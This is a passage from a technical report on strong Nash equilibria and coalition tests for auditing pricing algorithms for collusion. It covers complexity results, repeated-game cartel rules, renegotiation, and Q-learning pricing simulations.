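In that test, every game with a strong equilibrium had one in pure strategies. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013) explain why in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*. A player randomises between two actions only if both earn it the same payoff. In a strong equilibrium, no two players can both gain by shifting their probabilities together. In a two-player game, the payoffs from all the action pairs in use must therefore lie on one straight line, along which one player can gain only if the other does not.

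The coin-tossing outcome in the example meets this requirement, because the payoffs in each of the four cells add up to 5, and it is a strong equilibrium. If the top left cell paid 5.1 and 0.1 instead of 5 and 0, the four payoff pairs would no longer lie on a line. The game would still have a coin-tossing equilibrium, with slightly different probabilities, but both players would gain if each chose its first action a little more often, and the game would no longer have any strong equilibrium.

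Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015) prove in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* that, for any number of players, games with a strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises have measure zero. If payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting such a game would be zero. The result holds even if only single players and pairs can deviate.

A search can therefore usually stop after testing the pure outcomes. This makes the problem easier in terms of smoothed complexity, the expected running time after a little random noise is added to every payoff. For a fixed number of players, finding a strong equilibrium or showing that there is none has polynomial smoothed complexity. Finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't, unless a widely held conjecture about the class PPAD is false. So although a strong equilibrium is harder to find than a Nash equilibrium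 in the worst case, it is easier once the payoffs are slightly perturbed. The noise removes the candidates that are hard to find, and often leaves no strong equilibrium at all.

These results apply less directly to pricing games, where a few cost and demand parameters determine all the profits. The payoffs therefore do not vary independently, and a result that holds for almost all games may not hold for almost all pricing games. But estimation error acts much like random noise. An auditor who has to estimate profits could hardly ever confirm that sellers who randomise are in a strong equilibrium, because even the smallest error can destroy the alignment that such an equilibrium requires.

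### Sparse markets

With more sellers, the full payoff table is too long to write down, and whether the check is feasible depends on which sellers compete with each other. If each of the 20 petrol stations in the first section's row can choose from 15 prices, their payoff tables have 61,200 entries in total, but there are about 3.3 × 10²³ joint deviations.

An auditor can check the current prices by working along the road from one end. For every pair of prices that two neighbouring stations might charge, the auditor records whether the stations already passed could set prices at which every station that changed its price gains. A station's profit depends on at most three prices, so adding each station to the record means checking 3,375 combinations. The current prices are a strong equilibrium if and only if the record at the far end contains no set of changes from which every station involved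 gains.

Gottlob and colleagues prove that a similar method works in polynomial time for every acyclic graphical game. A game is acyclic in their sense if the groups made up of each player and its neighbours can be arranged in a tree so that the groups containing any given player form a connected part of the tree. The four-player game with the formula in the previous section is acyclic, and so are its larger versions. The larger versions are hard only because a short program describes T's payoff. If T's payoff is written out as a long table instead, checking takes polynomial time in the length of the table.

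Deciding whether an acyclic game has a strong equilibrium remains NP-complete even if no player has more than three neighbours. In the proof, Gottlob and colleagues place one player for each clause of a formula at the bottom of a tree. Each of these players names a variable, or the negation of one, that would make its clause true. If one player names x and another names "not x", the players on the path between them can gain by moving together. The two may be far apart in the tree, so no single player can detect the conflict. A strong equilibrium exists exactly when the clause players can all avoid contradicting one another, that is, when the formula has a solution.

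An auditor testing the prices that agents charge today needs only the check, which is easy in these markets. But Gottlob and colleagues consider acyclic games too restrictive for most practical purposes. They regard low treewidth as a more realistic assumption and show that it makes pure Nash and Pareto equilibria easy to find when the payoff tables are given. Special kinds of payoff can also help. Liu and colleagues cite polynomial-time methods for finding strong equilibria in coordination games on trees and in certain congestion games, where players share resources that become less rewarding as more players use them.

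### Minimising the average gain

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed the outcome with the lowest coalition exploitability as a substitute for a strong equilibrium. Formally, they look for

min over π of max over S and y of (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} E_{x∼π}[uᵢ(x[S→y]) − uᵢ(x)].

Here π is a probability distribution over outcomes, which the players follow using a shared random signal. S is a coalition with |S| members, and y lists the actions they switch to. The coalition must choose y before seeing the signal. E is the expected value over outcomes x drawn from π.

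In the two-seller table of the first section, the minimum is 2, compared with 4 when both sellers price low or both price high. The sellers can reach it by using a public coin toss to decide whether both price high or both price low, which earns each of them 8 on average. If one seller deviates by always pricing low, it earns 10, a gain of 2. If both deviate together by always pricing high, each also gains 2. This outcome is the most stable on this measure, and its profit index is 0.5, halfway between competition and full collusion.

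Averaging gains makes sense if the winners in a coalition can compensate the losers. If one seller gains 10 and its partner loses 2, the average gain is 4, but the partner would not take part without a side payment. Human cartels sometimes arrange such payments, but a program that only sets prices has no direct way to make them. A coalition exploitability of zero means that no coalition has a deviation from which every member gains, but a positive value does not prove that one exists.

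The smallest gain within each coalition is closer to the definition of a strong equilibrium, but, as the previous section explained, minimising it is intractable even if the network has a treewidth of only two. Liu and colleagues can handle the average, weighted averages and the largest gain.

### How treewidth limits the method

Liu and colleagues link two players if some player's payoff depends on the actions of both. They then put the players into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two linked players must share at least one group, and the groups that contain a given player must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. For the stations along the road, groups of three consecutive stations are enough, so the treewidth is 2.

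A single large competitor can change this. Suppose a supermarket's profit depends on the prices of 19 local shops that do not compete with one another. All 20 sellers affect the supermarket's profit, so every pair is linked and the network is complete, with treewidth 19. The network is also complete in any market where every seller's demand depends on every price, so sparsity does not help there.

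The algorithm simulates a contest between two players. The correlator chooses outcomes to leave coalitions little to gain, and the deviator chooses a coalition and its new actions. In each round, both choose what would have worked best against the other's past choices, with some random noise added. They can find these choices by working through the groups in the tree, much as the auditor worked along the road, instead of searching every combination of actions. Over T rounds, the average of the correlator's choices approaches the least exploitable outcome, with an error proportional to 1/√T.

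With A actions per player and treewidth w, the running time is proportional to

T × (number of coalitions) × (number of groups) × A^(w+1).

The 20 stations form 210 coalitions if only single stations and pairs are counted. With 18 groups and 15³ price combinations per group, each round takes about 13 million basic steps, which is easily manageable. Including every coalition would raise their number to more than a million. Restricting the search to small coalitions avoids this work, but it would miss deviations such as the one by 17 players in the previous section.

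Liu and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. If the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no method can reduce the factor A^w to (A − ζ)^w for any fixed ζ > 0, so the running time must grow exponentially with the treewidth. The hypothesis states that the satisfiability problem with n variables cannot be solved in time proportional to (2 − ζ)ⁿ. In its usual form, it implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms refuted a few months later, so the proof no longer supports the exact rate.

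A weaker limit still holds for concisely described games: unless P = NP, no method can run in time polynomial in both the number of players N and the treewidth. The treewidth is always smaller than N, so such a method would run in time polynomial in N alone, and the problem is NP-hard for these games. Auditors can still expect the running time to rise steeply with treewidth, though perhaps not as fast as A^w.

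### What a tolerance lets through

An approximate test needs a tolerance because it will rarely find that nobody could gain anything by deviating. Liu and colleagues calculate the highest total payoff that coordinated outcomes can reach with a tolerance of ε, meaning that no single player can gain more than ε by deviating. If the players are sellers, this total is their joint profit.

In the two-seller table, even a small tolerance can let some collusive profit through, because each seller can earn 6 + ε under a tolerance of ε, for any ε up to 4. For example, suppose a shared signal tells both sellers to price high a quarter of the time and low otherwise. Each earns 7 on average, and a seller that switched to always pricing low would earn 8. A test for unilateral deviations with a tolerance of 1 would pass this outcome, although its profit index is 0.25.

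Ordinary learning methods do not minimise coalition exploitability. In random games, Liu and colleagues found that four standard methods all left coalitions with much more to gain than the best achievable outcome did. In larger games made up of two-player interactions, the possible gain increased with the size of the game, even when they counted only coalitions of one or two players. Positive exploitability is therefore normal for agents that learn independently, so an auditor would need a benchmark to judge whether a particular value is unusual.

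### Joint deviations in repeated play

Suppose two sellers in a repeated market each choose among 15 prices and remember only the last period's prices. The market then has 225 states, one for each possible pair of last-period prices. A pure rule assigns a price to each state, so each seller has 15²²⁵ pure rules, a number with 265 digits.

If the rival keeps to its rule, each price a seller might charge in a given state leads to a known profit and next state, or to known probabilities of these if the rival randomises. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can then find the seller's best rule without trying every possible rule, in time polynomial in the number of states and prices. This does not conflict with Rajasekaran and Vardi's hardness result, because the calculation is for a fixed number of sellers and lists every state explicitly.

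The same approach can find joint deviations. The calculation below is the report's own and not a published result, although it rests on standard facts about planning problems of this kind. Let K be a coalition, and suppose that all sellers outside K keep to known rules that depend only on the last period. Let z(s, p) be the share of time, weighted by the discount factor δ, that the market spends in state s while the coalition charges the combination of prices p. These shares must be non-negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

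Σ_p z(s′, p) = (1 − δ) · [s′ = s₀] + δ · Σ_{s,p} P(s′ | s, p) · z(s, p).

Here s₀ is the starting state, the square bracket equals 1 if s′ = s₀ and 0 otherwise, and P(s′ | s, p) is the probability that s′ follows when the coalition charges p in state s. The equation ensures that the market enters each state as often as the shares require.

Let uᵢ(s, p) be member i's expected profit in one period, given how the outsiders price in state s. Its discounted average profit is then Σ_{s,p} z(s, p) · uᵢ(s, p), which is linear in the unknown shares z(s, p). Let vᵢ be what member i earns under the current rules. The linear program finds the largest t such that every member i earns at least vᵢ + t. The coalition has a profitable joint deviation from the starting state s₀ exactly when this t is positive, and the solution then gives the prices to charge in each state.

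The number t is the smallest gain within the coalition, which is what the definition of a strong equilibrium requires. Minimising this quantity over all outcomes is intractable, but here the agents' current rules are given, and the check only has to test them one coalition at a time. The members may need a shared random signal to carry out the deviation. If they had to randomise independently, their probabilities would multiply and the problem would no longer be linear. A longer memory would not help them, because the outsiders respond only to the last period.

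With n sellers and k coalition members, the program has 15^(n+k) unknowns. Three sellers and a coalition of two give 759,375 unknowns, which ordinary software can handle. Five sellers and a coalition of four give about 38 billion. If every seller belongs to the coalition, no outsiders are left to react to past prices, so the auditor only needs to consider the 15ⁿ price combinations of a single period. Otherwise, the auditor must know how the outsiders would respond in every state, including states that have never occurred.

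### Finding equilibria of repeated games

An auditor starts from the rules that agents already use, so it doesn't have to find an equilibrium. The difficulty of finding one still matters because it might limit which equilibria the agents can reach. The folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games, suggests that finding one should be easy. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax value, which is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down. One could therefore choose target payoffs and work out the punishments that support them.

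Michael Littman and Peter Stone turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm for two players. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *The myth of the Folk Theorem*, showed that it does not extend to three. They convert any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even when it is repeated, correspond to those of the original game played once. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is therefore as hard as finding one of a two-player one-shot game, which is PPAD-hard. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that Littman and Stone's method fails with three or more players because the minimax values needed for punishments become NP-hard to compute.

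Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, dispute the conclusion that repeated games are intractable. They assume that the players are programs with limited computing time that can remember earlier calculations, and that such a program must be able to compute any deviation. If secure public-key encryption exists, an approximate equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time. Their method also works for graphical games in which each player has a limited number of neighbours.

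In this equilibrium, the players repeat a fixed sequence of actions until somebody deviates. The others then use encryption to agree on a secret random number, and use it to generate coordinated punishments that the deviator cannot predict. They exchange the encrypted messages through their moves in the game, so they need no separate channel. Pricing agents would send the messages as prices. To make the threats credible, Halpern and colleagues also describe a version in which punishments end after a limited time and the players regularly change their keys.

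Many games are easier to solve than the worst case, even without encryption. *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) describes an algorithm that usually finds an equilibrium quickly in random games, including those with more than two players. The algorithm sometimes fails, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it assumes players care about their long-run average payoff, without discounting the future.

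All of these results concern Nash equilibria, not strong ones, and the hard cases are games constructed to be hard. Pricing games often have equilibria that are easy to write down. If the competitive prices of the one-shot game are known, charging them in every period is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the sellers are patient enough, the collusive scheme from the first section, which punishes undercutting with a price war, is also an equilibrium. The fact that equilibria are hard to find in general is therefore no reason to think that pricing agents cannot find a collusive one.

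## What a coalition test says about prices

In a repeated market, competitive pricing and collusion can both be Nash equilibria, so both may pass a test for unilateral deviations. A test for joint deviations can tell them apart, but if the sellers are patient enough, its results are the reverse of what an auditor would want. Competitive prices fail because all the sellers could gain by raising them, while a well-designed cartel passes because its members have nothing left to gain.

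### Competitive pricing in a repeated market

Suppose the two sellers from the first section meet every period, with no known end date. Each earns 10 per period if both price high and 6 if both price low. If only one prices high, it earns 2 and its rival earns 14. A stream of profits x₀, x₁, x₂, … is worth as much as a constant profit of (1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) per period, where δ is the discount factor, so streams can be compared by this average.

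If both sellers price low in every period, whatever has happened before, each earns 6. A seller that raises its price alone earns 2 in that period, and its rival does not respond. "Always low" is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every δ. It is never a strong equilibrium, because the sellers would each earn 10 if they switched to high prices together.

The Pareto and coalition-proof tests are more lenient because they count only some joint moves. With two sellers, the two tests are equivalent because a joint move is self-enforcing exactly when it leads to another Nash equilibrium. Always low therefore fails both tests if another equilibrium gives each seller more than 6.

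Whether such an equilibrium exists depends on δ. A seller that prices high instead of low gives up 4 in that period, whatever its rival does, and its rival earns 8 more. The rival can return the favour later, but 8 earned in the next period is worth only 8δ today, so the exchange is worthwhile only if 8δ ≥ 4. If δ is below 1/2, every Nash equilibrium leads to low prices in every period, and always low passes the two lenient tests. If δ is at least 1/2, some equilibria have high prices, and always low fails both tests.

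### A cartel rule that passes every test

In one such equilibrium, both sellers price high. If one undercuts, it must price high in the next period while its rival prices low, and then both return to high prices. A seller that departs from the rule at any other point, including during a punishment, faces the same punishment in the next period. If both depart at once, they continue as though neither had.

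An undercutter earns 14 instead of 10 immediately, a gain of 4. In the next period it earns 2 instead of 10, a loss of 8. Undercutting therefore does not increase the seller's total discounted profit if 8δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, for example, a seller that undercuts once earns a discounted average of 9.68 per period instead of 10.

The same calculation applies to a seller that skips its penance. By pricing low, it earns 6 instead of 2, but it must then do the penance in the next period, earning 2 instead of 10. The rival has no reason to price high during the penance, because it would earn 10 instead of 14. When players discount the future, no series of departures from the rule is profitable unless some single departure is. The rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium after every possible history.

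The sellers cannot both gain by deviating together either. While both price high, their joint profit is 20, the most the market offers. During A's penance, A earns 2 and B earns 14. Add A's profit to twice B's profit in each cell of the table:

- both high: 10 + 2 × 10 = 30
- A high, B low: 2 + 2 × 14 = 30
- A low, B high: 14 + 2 × 2 = 18
- both low: 6 + 2 × 6 = 18

The penance and the return to high prices yield 30 in every period. A plan that is better for both sellers would have to yield more than 30 in some period, and no cell does. The same argument applies to B's penance, with the sellers' roles exchanged. Every continuation of the rule is therefore Pareto-efficient for the sellers, meaning that no other plan gives both of them more. The rule passes the Pareto, coalition-proof and strong tests, at the start and after every history.

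### Permanent reversion to low prices

A simpler cartel rule is to price high until somebody undercuts and then price low forever. An undercutter gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later period, so this threat also deters undercutting if δ ≥ 1/2. At the start, each seller expects 10 per period and the two have no better joint plan, so the rule is a strong equilibrium. After an undercut, however, each expects only 6 per period, and both would gain by returning to high prices together.

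A strong perfect equilibrium excludes such cases because it must be a strong equilibrium after every history. The table shows the results for the two-seller market, assuming δ ≥ 1/2 when the market has no known end.

| Conduct | Game | Nash | Pareto and coalition-proof | Strong | Strong perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | Played once | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Both high | Played once | fail | fail | fail | fail |
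| Always low | Repeated, known last period | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Always low | Repeated, no known end | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Always high, no punishment | Repeated, no known end | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| High, with permanent reversion | Repeated, no known end | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| High, with one-period penance | Repeated, no known end | pass | pass | pass | pass |

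A known last period matters because both sellers price low in it, whatever happened before. Pricing high in the second-to-last period therefore earns no later reward, so they price low then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. No equilibrium has high prices, so low prices pass the lenient tests.

In the last three rows, the sellers charge the same prices, high in every period. An auditor cannot tell from the prices alone which rule produced them, although one rule passes every test and another fails them all. An auditor who ignored repetition would also misjudge the two cartels, because undercutting looks profitable without the punishment.

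### Strong equilibria of repeated games

The cartel can also succeed under other rules. Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted in 2025) characterised all the payoffs that strong equilibria of an endlessly repeated game can produce when players care about their long-run average. Sorin (1992) explains in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* that these are exactly the payoffs in the β-core of the one-shot game. A list of payoffs is in the β-core if, for every coalition, the players outside it have a combination of actions that prevents its members from all doing better, however they reply. In the repeated game, the outsiders use these actions to punish a coalition that deviates.

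In the β-core for the two sellers, each must receive at least 6, because either seller can hold the other to 6 by pricing low. The payoffs must also be efficient for the sellers, because no outsider can restrain them when they act together. The β-core therefore runs from (6, 12) through (10, 10) to (12, 6). The sellers reach (12, 6), for instance, if both price high in half the periods and A undercuts B in the other half.

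Average profit per seller is at least 9 in all these cases, compared with 6 under competition, so the profit index is at least 0.75. In this market, an auditor who certified only strong equilibria would certify only outcomes where profits are at least three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Rubinstein (1980) introduced the strong perfect equilibrium in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*. He found that the stricter condition excludes no payoffs if players care only about long-run averages. A punishment of any finite length then doesn't lower the punishers' averages, so they can always carry it out. The condition does matter under the "overtaking" criterion, which compares running totals and therefore counts temporary losses.

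In the one-shot market, competitive pricing passes the coalition-proof test of Bernheim and colleagues, because a move to high prices would not last. In an endless market it fails, because the sellers can move to the penance rule, which does last. The original definition covers only one-shot games and games of finite length, so the table's results for endless markets rely on the shortcut for two players.

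### Renegotiation

Research on renegotiation examines whether players would carry out a punishment if they could talk first. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object to permanent reversion because players could agree to abandon it. If sellers believe they can sustain high prices, a single past undercut gives them no reason to stop believing it, and one of them could propose to overlook the undercut.

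Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame-perfect and none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. Permanent reversion fails because the price war is worse for both than the high prices before it. The penance rule passes, and so does always pricing low, because it has only one continuation. Competition and an efficient cartel are therefore both stable by this criterion.

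A stricter version also compares each continuation with other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria. Always low fails this version if δ ≥ 1/2, because the penance rule gives both sellers more. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently developed the weak condition but strengthened it differently. Farrell and Maskin report that only cyclical behaviour meets this stronger condition in some versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at some intermediate discount factors.

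Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it can secure alone, even when they can renegotiate. They do so with punishments from which the punisher always profits. The penance rule is a punishment of this kind, and it needs no more patience than permanent reversion does. Economists had at first expected renegotiation to damage cooperation much more. Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that only the one-shot outcome would survive it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which for the two sellers would mean low prices forever. A reviewer of the version of van Damme's paper published in 1989 called this conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

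The evidence on whether talking helps or hurts real cartels is mixed. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argued that a ban on meetings may help firms collude, because it stops them from calling off a price war and so makes the threat of one credible. This works only if the penalty for meeting is modest, so that firms can still meet to set up the cartel. But when Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, let human subjects renegotiate in a laboratory game, collusion became easier. For pricing programs that cannot communicate, failing a renegotiation test is weak evidence that their cartel would break down, because they cannot negotiate a truce.

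### Markets with more prices

In the two-seller table, a seller can choose only "high" or "low", which makes punishment simple. Farrell and Maskin also analyze two standard models in which firms choose from a continuous range. In *Renegotiation* (1989), their reply to van Damme, they stress that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case and that renegotiation restricts collusion in most games.

In their model of quantity competition, two firms with no costs sell at a price of 2 minus their total output. The monopoly profit is 1, and without collusion each firm earns 4/9. To punish a firm efficiently, the firms agree that it produces nothing while its rival produces the monopoly output of 1 and takes the whole profit. The offender could earn 1/4 by cheating and producing 1/2. Sufficiently patient firms can therefore use the punishment if each normally earns more than 1/4. A cartel that splits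 the monopoly profit equally meets this condition and is strong perfect, but one that gives a firm a tenth of the profit does not meet it.

Price competition with identical goods is different, because a firm can take the whole market by slightly undercutting its rival. To profit from a punishment, the punisher has to charge a price above cost, and the offender can undercut that too. The punisher can prevent this only by randomising over prices, some of them below the monopoly price, which wastes part of the joint profit. A full cartel can be weakly renegotiation-proof if each firm receives more than about 32 per cent of the profit, but no strong perfect equilibrium exists. For patient firms, no equilibrium meets the stricter version of renegotiation-proofness either. Competitive pricing and an equal cartel therefore both pass the weak test and fail the strict ones.

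Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general sufficient condition and repaired the proof with slightly stricter assumptions. The conclusion about the penance rule does not depend on that proof, because the calculation above covers every case directly. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient for the players if they are patient enough. When the players are sellers, an efficient outcome is one in which they cannot both earn more, so it is collusive unless competition already produces such an outcome.

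Competitive prices fail the strong Nash test in most markets where products are similar but not identical. Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 1 − p + q/2 units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Under one-shot competition, both charge 2/3 and each earns about 0.44. If both charge 1, each earns 0.5. Even a tiny joint increase from 2/3 benefits both, because 2/3 is already each seller's best price given its rival's. Raising its own price slightly therefore barely reduces a seller's profit, while its rival's increase sends it more customers.

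The same reasoning applies to any two sellers of competing products in a larger market, even if the others keep their prices unchanged, so a test restricted to pairs would still reject competitive pricing. But with three or more sellers of identical goods, two that raised their prices would lose all their customers to the others, and only a joint increase by all the sellers would be profitable.

### More than two sellers

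With more sellers, a cartel also has to deter groups of its own members from undercutting together. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts suited such cases, because smaller coalitions could renegotiate among themselves.

Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, address this with a "perfect coalitional equilibrium", in which no coalition can gain by departing from the plan, whatever has happened so far. They give coalitions less power than Aumann and Rubinstein did, because a coalition can agree on what to do now but cannot commit to a long-term plan of its own. Its members expect the original plan to determine what happens afterwards.

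In Ali and Liu's solution, the plan names one member of every possible coalition as a scapegoat. If sellers A and B undercut C together, the others treat A as the only offender. A would lose by joining in, so the coalition never forms. The method works if players are patient enough and no two players' payoffs always rise and fall together, as those of two shops would if both maximised their owner's total profit. Under these conditions, Ali and Liu find that deterring coalitions is no harder than deterring single players.

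The punishments have to be asymmetric. During a price war in which all sellers charge the same low price, they would all gain from even a one-period truce, so permanent reversion fails this test too. Ali and Liu prove that a plan that treats all players alike after every history can pass only if it gives them the highest symmetric payoff of the one-shot game and no coalition could improve on that outcome in a single play. This rules out symmetric schemes for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for collusion among oligopolists.

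Always low fails for the same reason, since the two sellers could raise their prices for one period, earn 10 instead of 6, and suffer no consequences. But very patient sellers could pass with average profits only slightly above 6, though their plan would have to punish a scapegoat whenever they raised their prices together without permission. Sellers can therefore pass Ali and Liu's test with almost any level of profit between competition and monopoly. To pass, they need a suitable system of punishments, which sellers that simply compete do not have.

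### How much all the sellers could gain together

An auditor might prefer to measure the size of the joint gain, as Liu and colleagues do with coalition exploitability. For the coalition of all sellers, the result is closely related to the profit index. Let π be the current average profit per seller, π_C the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Nobody outside this coalition can respond to its prices, so the most it can earn is π_M per seller, and its gain is π_M − π. By the definition of the profit index, 1 − index = (π_M − π)/(π_M − π_C). Therefore

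joint gain per seller = (1 − profit index) × (π_M − π_C).

In the two-seller market, π_M − π_C is 4. The joint gain shrinks as the cartel becomes more successful, from 4 under competition to 2 halfway to monopoly, 0.4 at an index of 0.9 and 0 under full collusion. An auditor who passed any conduct from which no coalition could gain more than 0.4 per member would fail competitive sellers and pass a cartel with an index of 0.9, as long as the cartel's punishments deterred undercutting.

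In the one-shot market, coalition exploitability was 4 for both low and high prices. For high prices, this was the amount a single seller could gain by undercutting the cartel. In the repeated market, the penance rule removes that gain, so the cartel's exploitability falls to 0, while the figure for always pricing low stays at 4.

If the market is symmetric and the sellers earn equal profits, each gains the amount in the formula. If their current profits differ, the formula gives only the average gain, and a seller that already earns more than π_M would need compensation to take part.

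A small joint gain does not prove collusion either. Two sellers whose products barely compete earn almost the same profit under competition as under joint control, so π_M − π_C is close to zero. Dividing the gain by π_M − π_C corrects for this, but the result is 1 minus the profit index. The test of the full coalition then adds no information to the index and, like the index, cannot distinguish collusion sustained by punishment from high prices with some other cause.

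### Counting the buyers as players

Cartels do well on these tests partly because all the players are sellers. Buyers lose from high prices, and if they were players too, a buyer and a single seller might form a coalition against the cartel.

Ali and Liu analyse such a market. In each period, one firm wants up to 10 units of a good, each worth 1 to it, and two suppliers can produce the good at no cost. Suppose the firm buys five units from each supplier at 0.6 per unit, leaving it a surplus of 4 and each supplier a profit of 3. If the firm and the suppliers meet only once, the firm could buy all 10 units from one supplier for a total of 5, which would raise both its surplus and that supplier's profit to 5. A similar deal can upset any price above zero, so in the only stable outcome the firm keeps the entire surplus of 10.

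This result depends on what the firm does when the suppliers raise the price. Ali and Liu assume that players outside a coalition pay its members nothing, so two suppliers acting without the firm have no customer. When prices are posted, buyers usually keep buying as long as the product is worth more to them than it costs. If both suppliers raised their price from 0 to 0.6 and the firm still bought 10 units, each supplier would gain 3. With such a buyer, the two suppliers can gain by deviating together from the competitive price, and the buyer and one supplier can gain by deviating together from any other price, so no price passes the strong test.

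To make the competitive price stable, the firm would have to refuse any higher price, even though refusing a price of 0.6 per unit would cost it a surplus of 4. A large buyer might do this to keep future prices down. A consumer who is one of thousands doesn't have this reason to refuse, because one consumer's refusal does not affect the price.

When the market repeats, the suppliers can also defend their profits against deals with the firm, provided that everyone can see all payments. With δ = 2/3, Ali and Liu show that the market can sustain a division in which the firm gets 4 and each supplier gets 3. If the firm and one supplier make a separate deal that gives the firm at least 4 in that period, the market reverts permanently to the competitive outcome. The supplier then gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, an average of at most 2, so it refuses the deal and keeps its 3. If the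 separate deal gives the firm less than 4, the others ignore it, so the firm has no reason to accept it.

Secret payments destroy this arrangement because the response can no longer depend on who got what. The firm could let one supplier keep the whole surplus of 10 in the current period, which is worth an average of 3.33 to the supplier, more than the 3 it would otherwise get. From the next period on, the firm would keep all 10, for an average of 6.67 instead of 4. Ali and Liu prove that no other scheme prevents such deals, so only the competitive outcome remains. By their account, a confidential rebate threatens a cartel much more than a discount that every rival's software can read.

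Large buyers can also resist collusion by saving up unfilled orders, as in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996). The backlog makes undercutting more tempting, so the colluding sellers have to agree on a lower price to prevent it. If delaying purchases costs the buyer little enough, the sellers cannot reach the monopoly profit, however patient they are. The sellers still collude, but less profitably, and large buyers pay less than small ones.

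Collusion can pass a coalition test even when the test includes buyers. *Cooperation and Efficiency in Markets* (Horniacek, 2011) uses a strict version of the strong perfect equilibrium to study how firms that buy and firms that sell can collude without any group of them having a reason to break away.

### What a pass does guarantee

Passing a coalition test guarantees stability only against the coalitions and strategies in the model. The penance rule is stable when the two sellers are the only players and can choose only prices. It may not be stable if a new competitor enters the market or a seller offers secret rebates to a large buyer. For the result to be meaningful, an auditor therefore has to decide first which groups could plausibly act together and what they could do.

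The guarantee is valuable when the conduct under test is honest and the joint deviations are the collusion one wants to prevent. An auction designer may want to know whether a bidding ring, a group that coordinates its bids, could cheat the seller. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and two bidders value the item at €100 and €80. If both bid their true values, the first wins and pays €80. If they form a ring, the second bids nothing, and the first pays the seller nothing and gives the second, say, €40 for staying out. Both gain at the seller's expense, so honest bidding correctly fails the test. If the seller instead sets a fixed price of €90, the first bidder buys at that price, and no agreement between the two bidders can lower it.

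## Simulations with learning algorithms that price and trade

The penance rule in the previous section keeps prices high and passes every coalition test, but designing it takes some game theory. Economists use simulated markets to test whether software can learn such rules by trial and error. The researcher knows the demand, the costs and the exact rule each program ends up with, so they can force any deviation and calculate what it earns.

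### Q-learning in a market with two sellers

Most of this research builds on the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. In it, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to produce. In every period, each program chooses one of 15 prices, which range from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Each choice depends only on the two prices from the previous period, so the market has 225 states. The programs start with no information about demand and cannot communicate.

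The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with one cell for every combination of state and price, or 3,375 cells in all. The cell Q(s, p) holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging p in state s and pricing as well as possible afterwards. When a program charges p in state s, earns a profit of π and reaches state s′, it replaces the old estimate with

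(1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)].

The maximum is over the prices p′ that the program could charge next. The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience. In the main experiment, α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.35 and the highest estimate in the next state is 6.2, then the new experience is worth 0.35 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.24, and the estimate rises from 6 to about 6.04.

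A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state, but sometimes it tries a random price. The probability of a random choice starts at 1 and falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. Training ends once the price with the highest estimate in each state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods for both programs. With learning and exploration settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues studied, training took 850,000 periods on average, which would be about 19 months at one price per minute.

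Over 1,000 sessions, the average profit index was 0.85, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across all learning and exploration settings. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The index fell to 0.16 when the discount factor δ was 0.35, and programs without memory also earned little more than competitive profits. This suggests that the high prices depend on the programs being able to respond to past prices and giving weight to future profit, as the theory of collusion predicts.

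### Forced price cuts and best responses

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that earned it the most in that period, and then let both programs follow their learned rules again. The other program lowered its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more during the price war than it had gained. Other one-period cuts, large and small, were also almost always unprofitable, and cuts that lasted five periods set off a similar price war.

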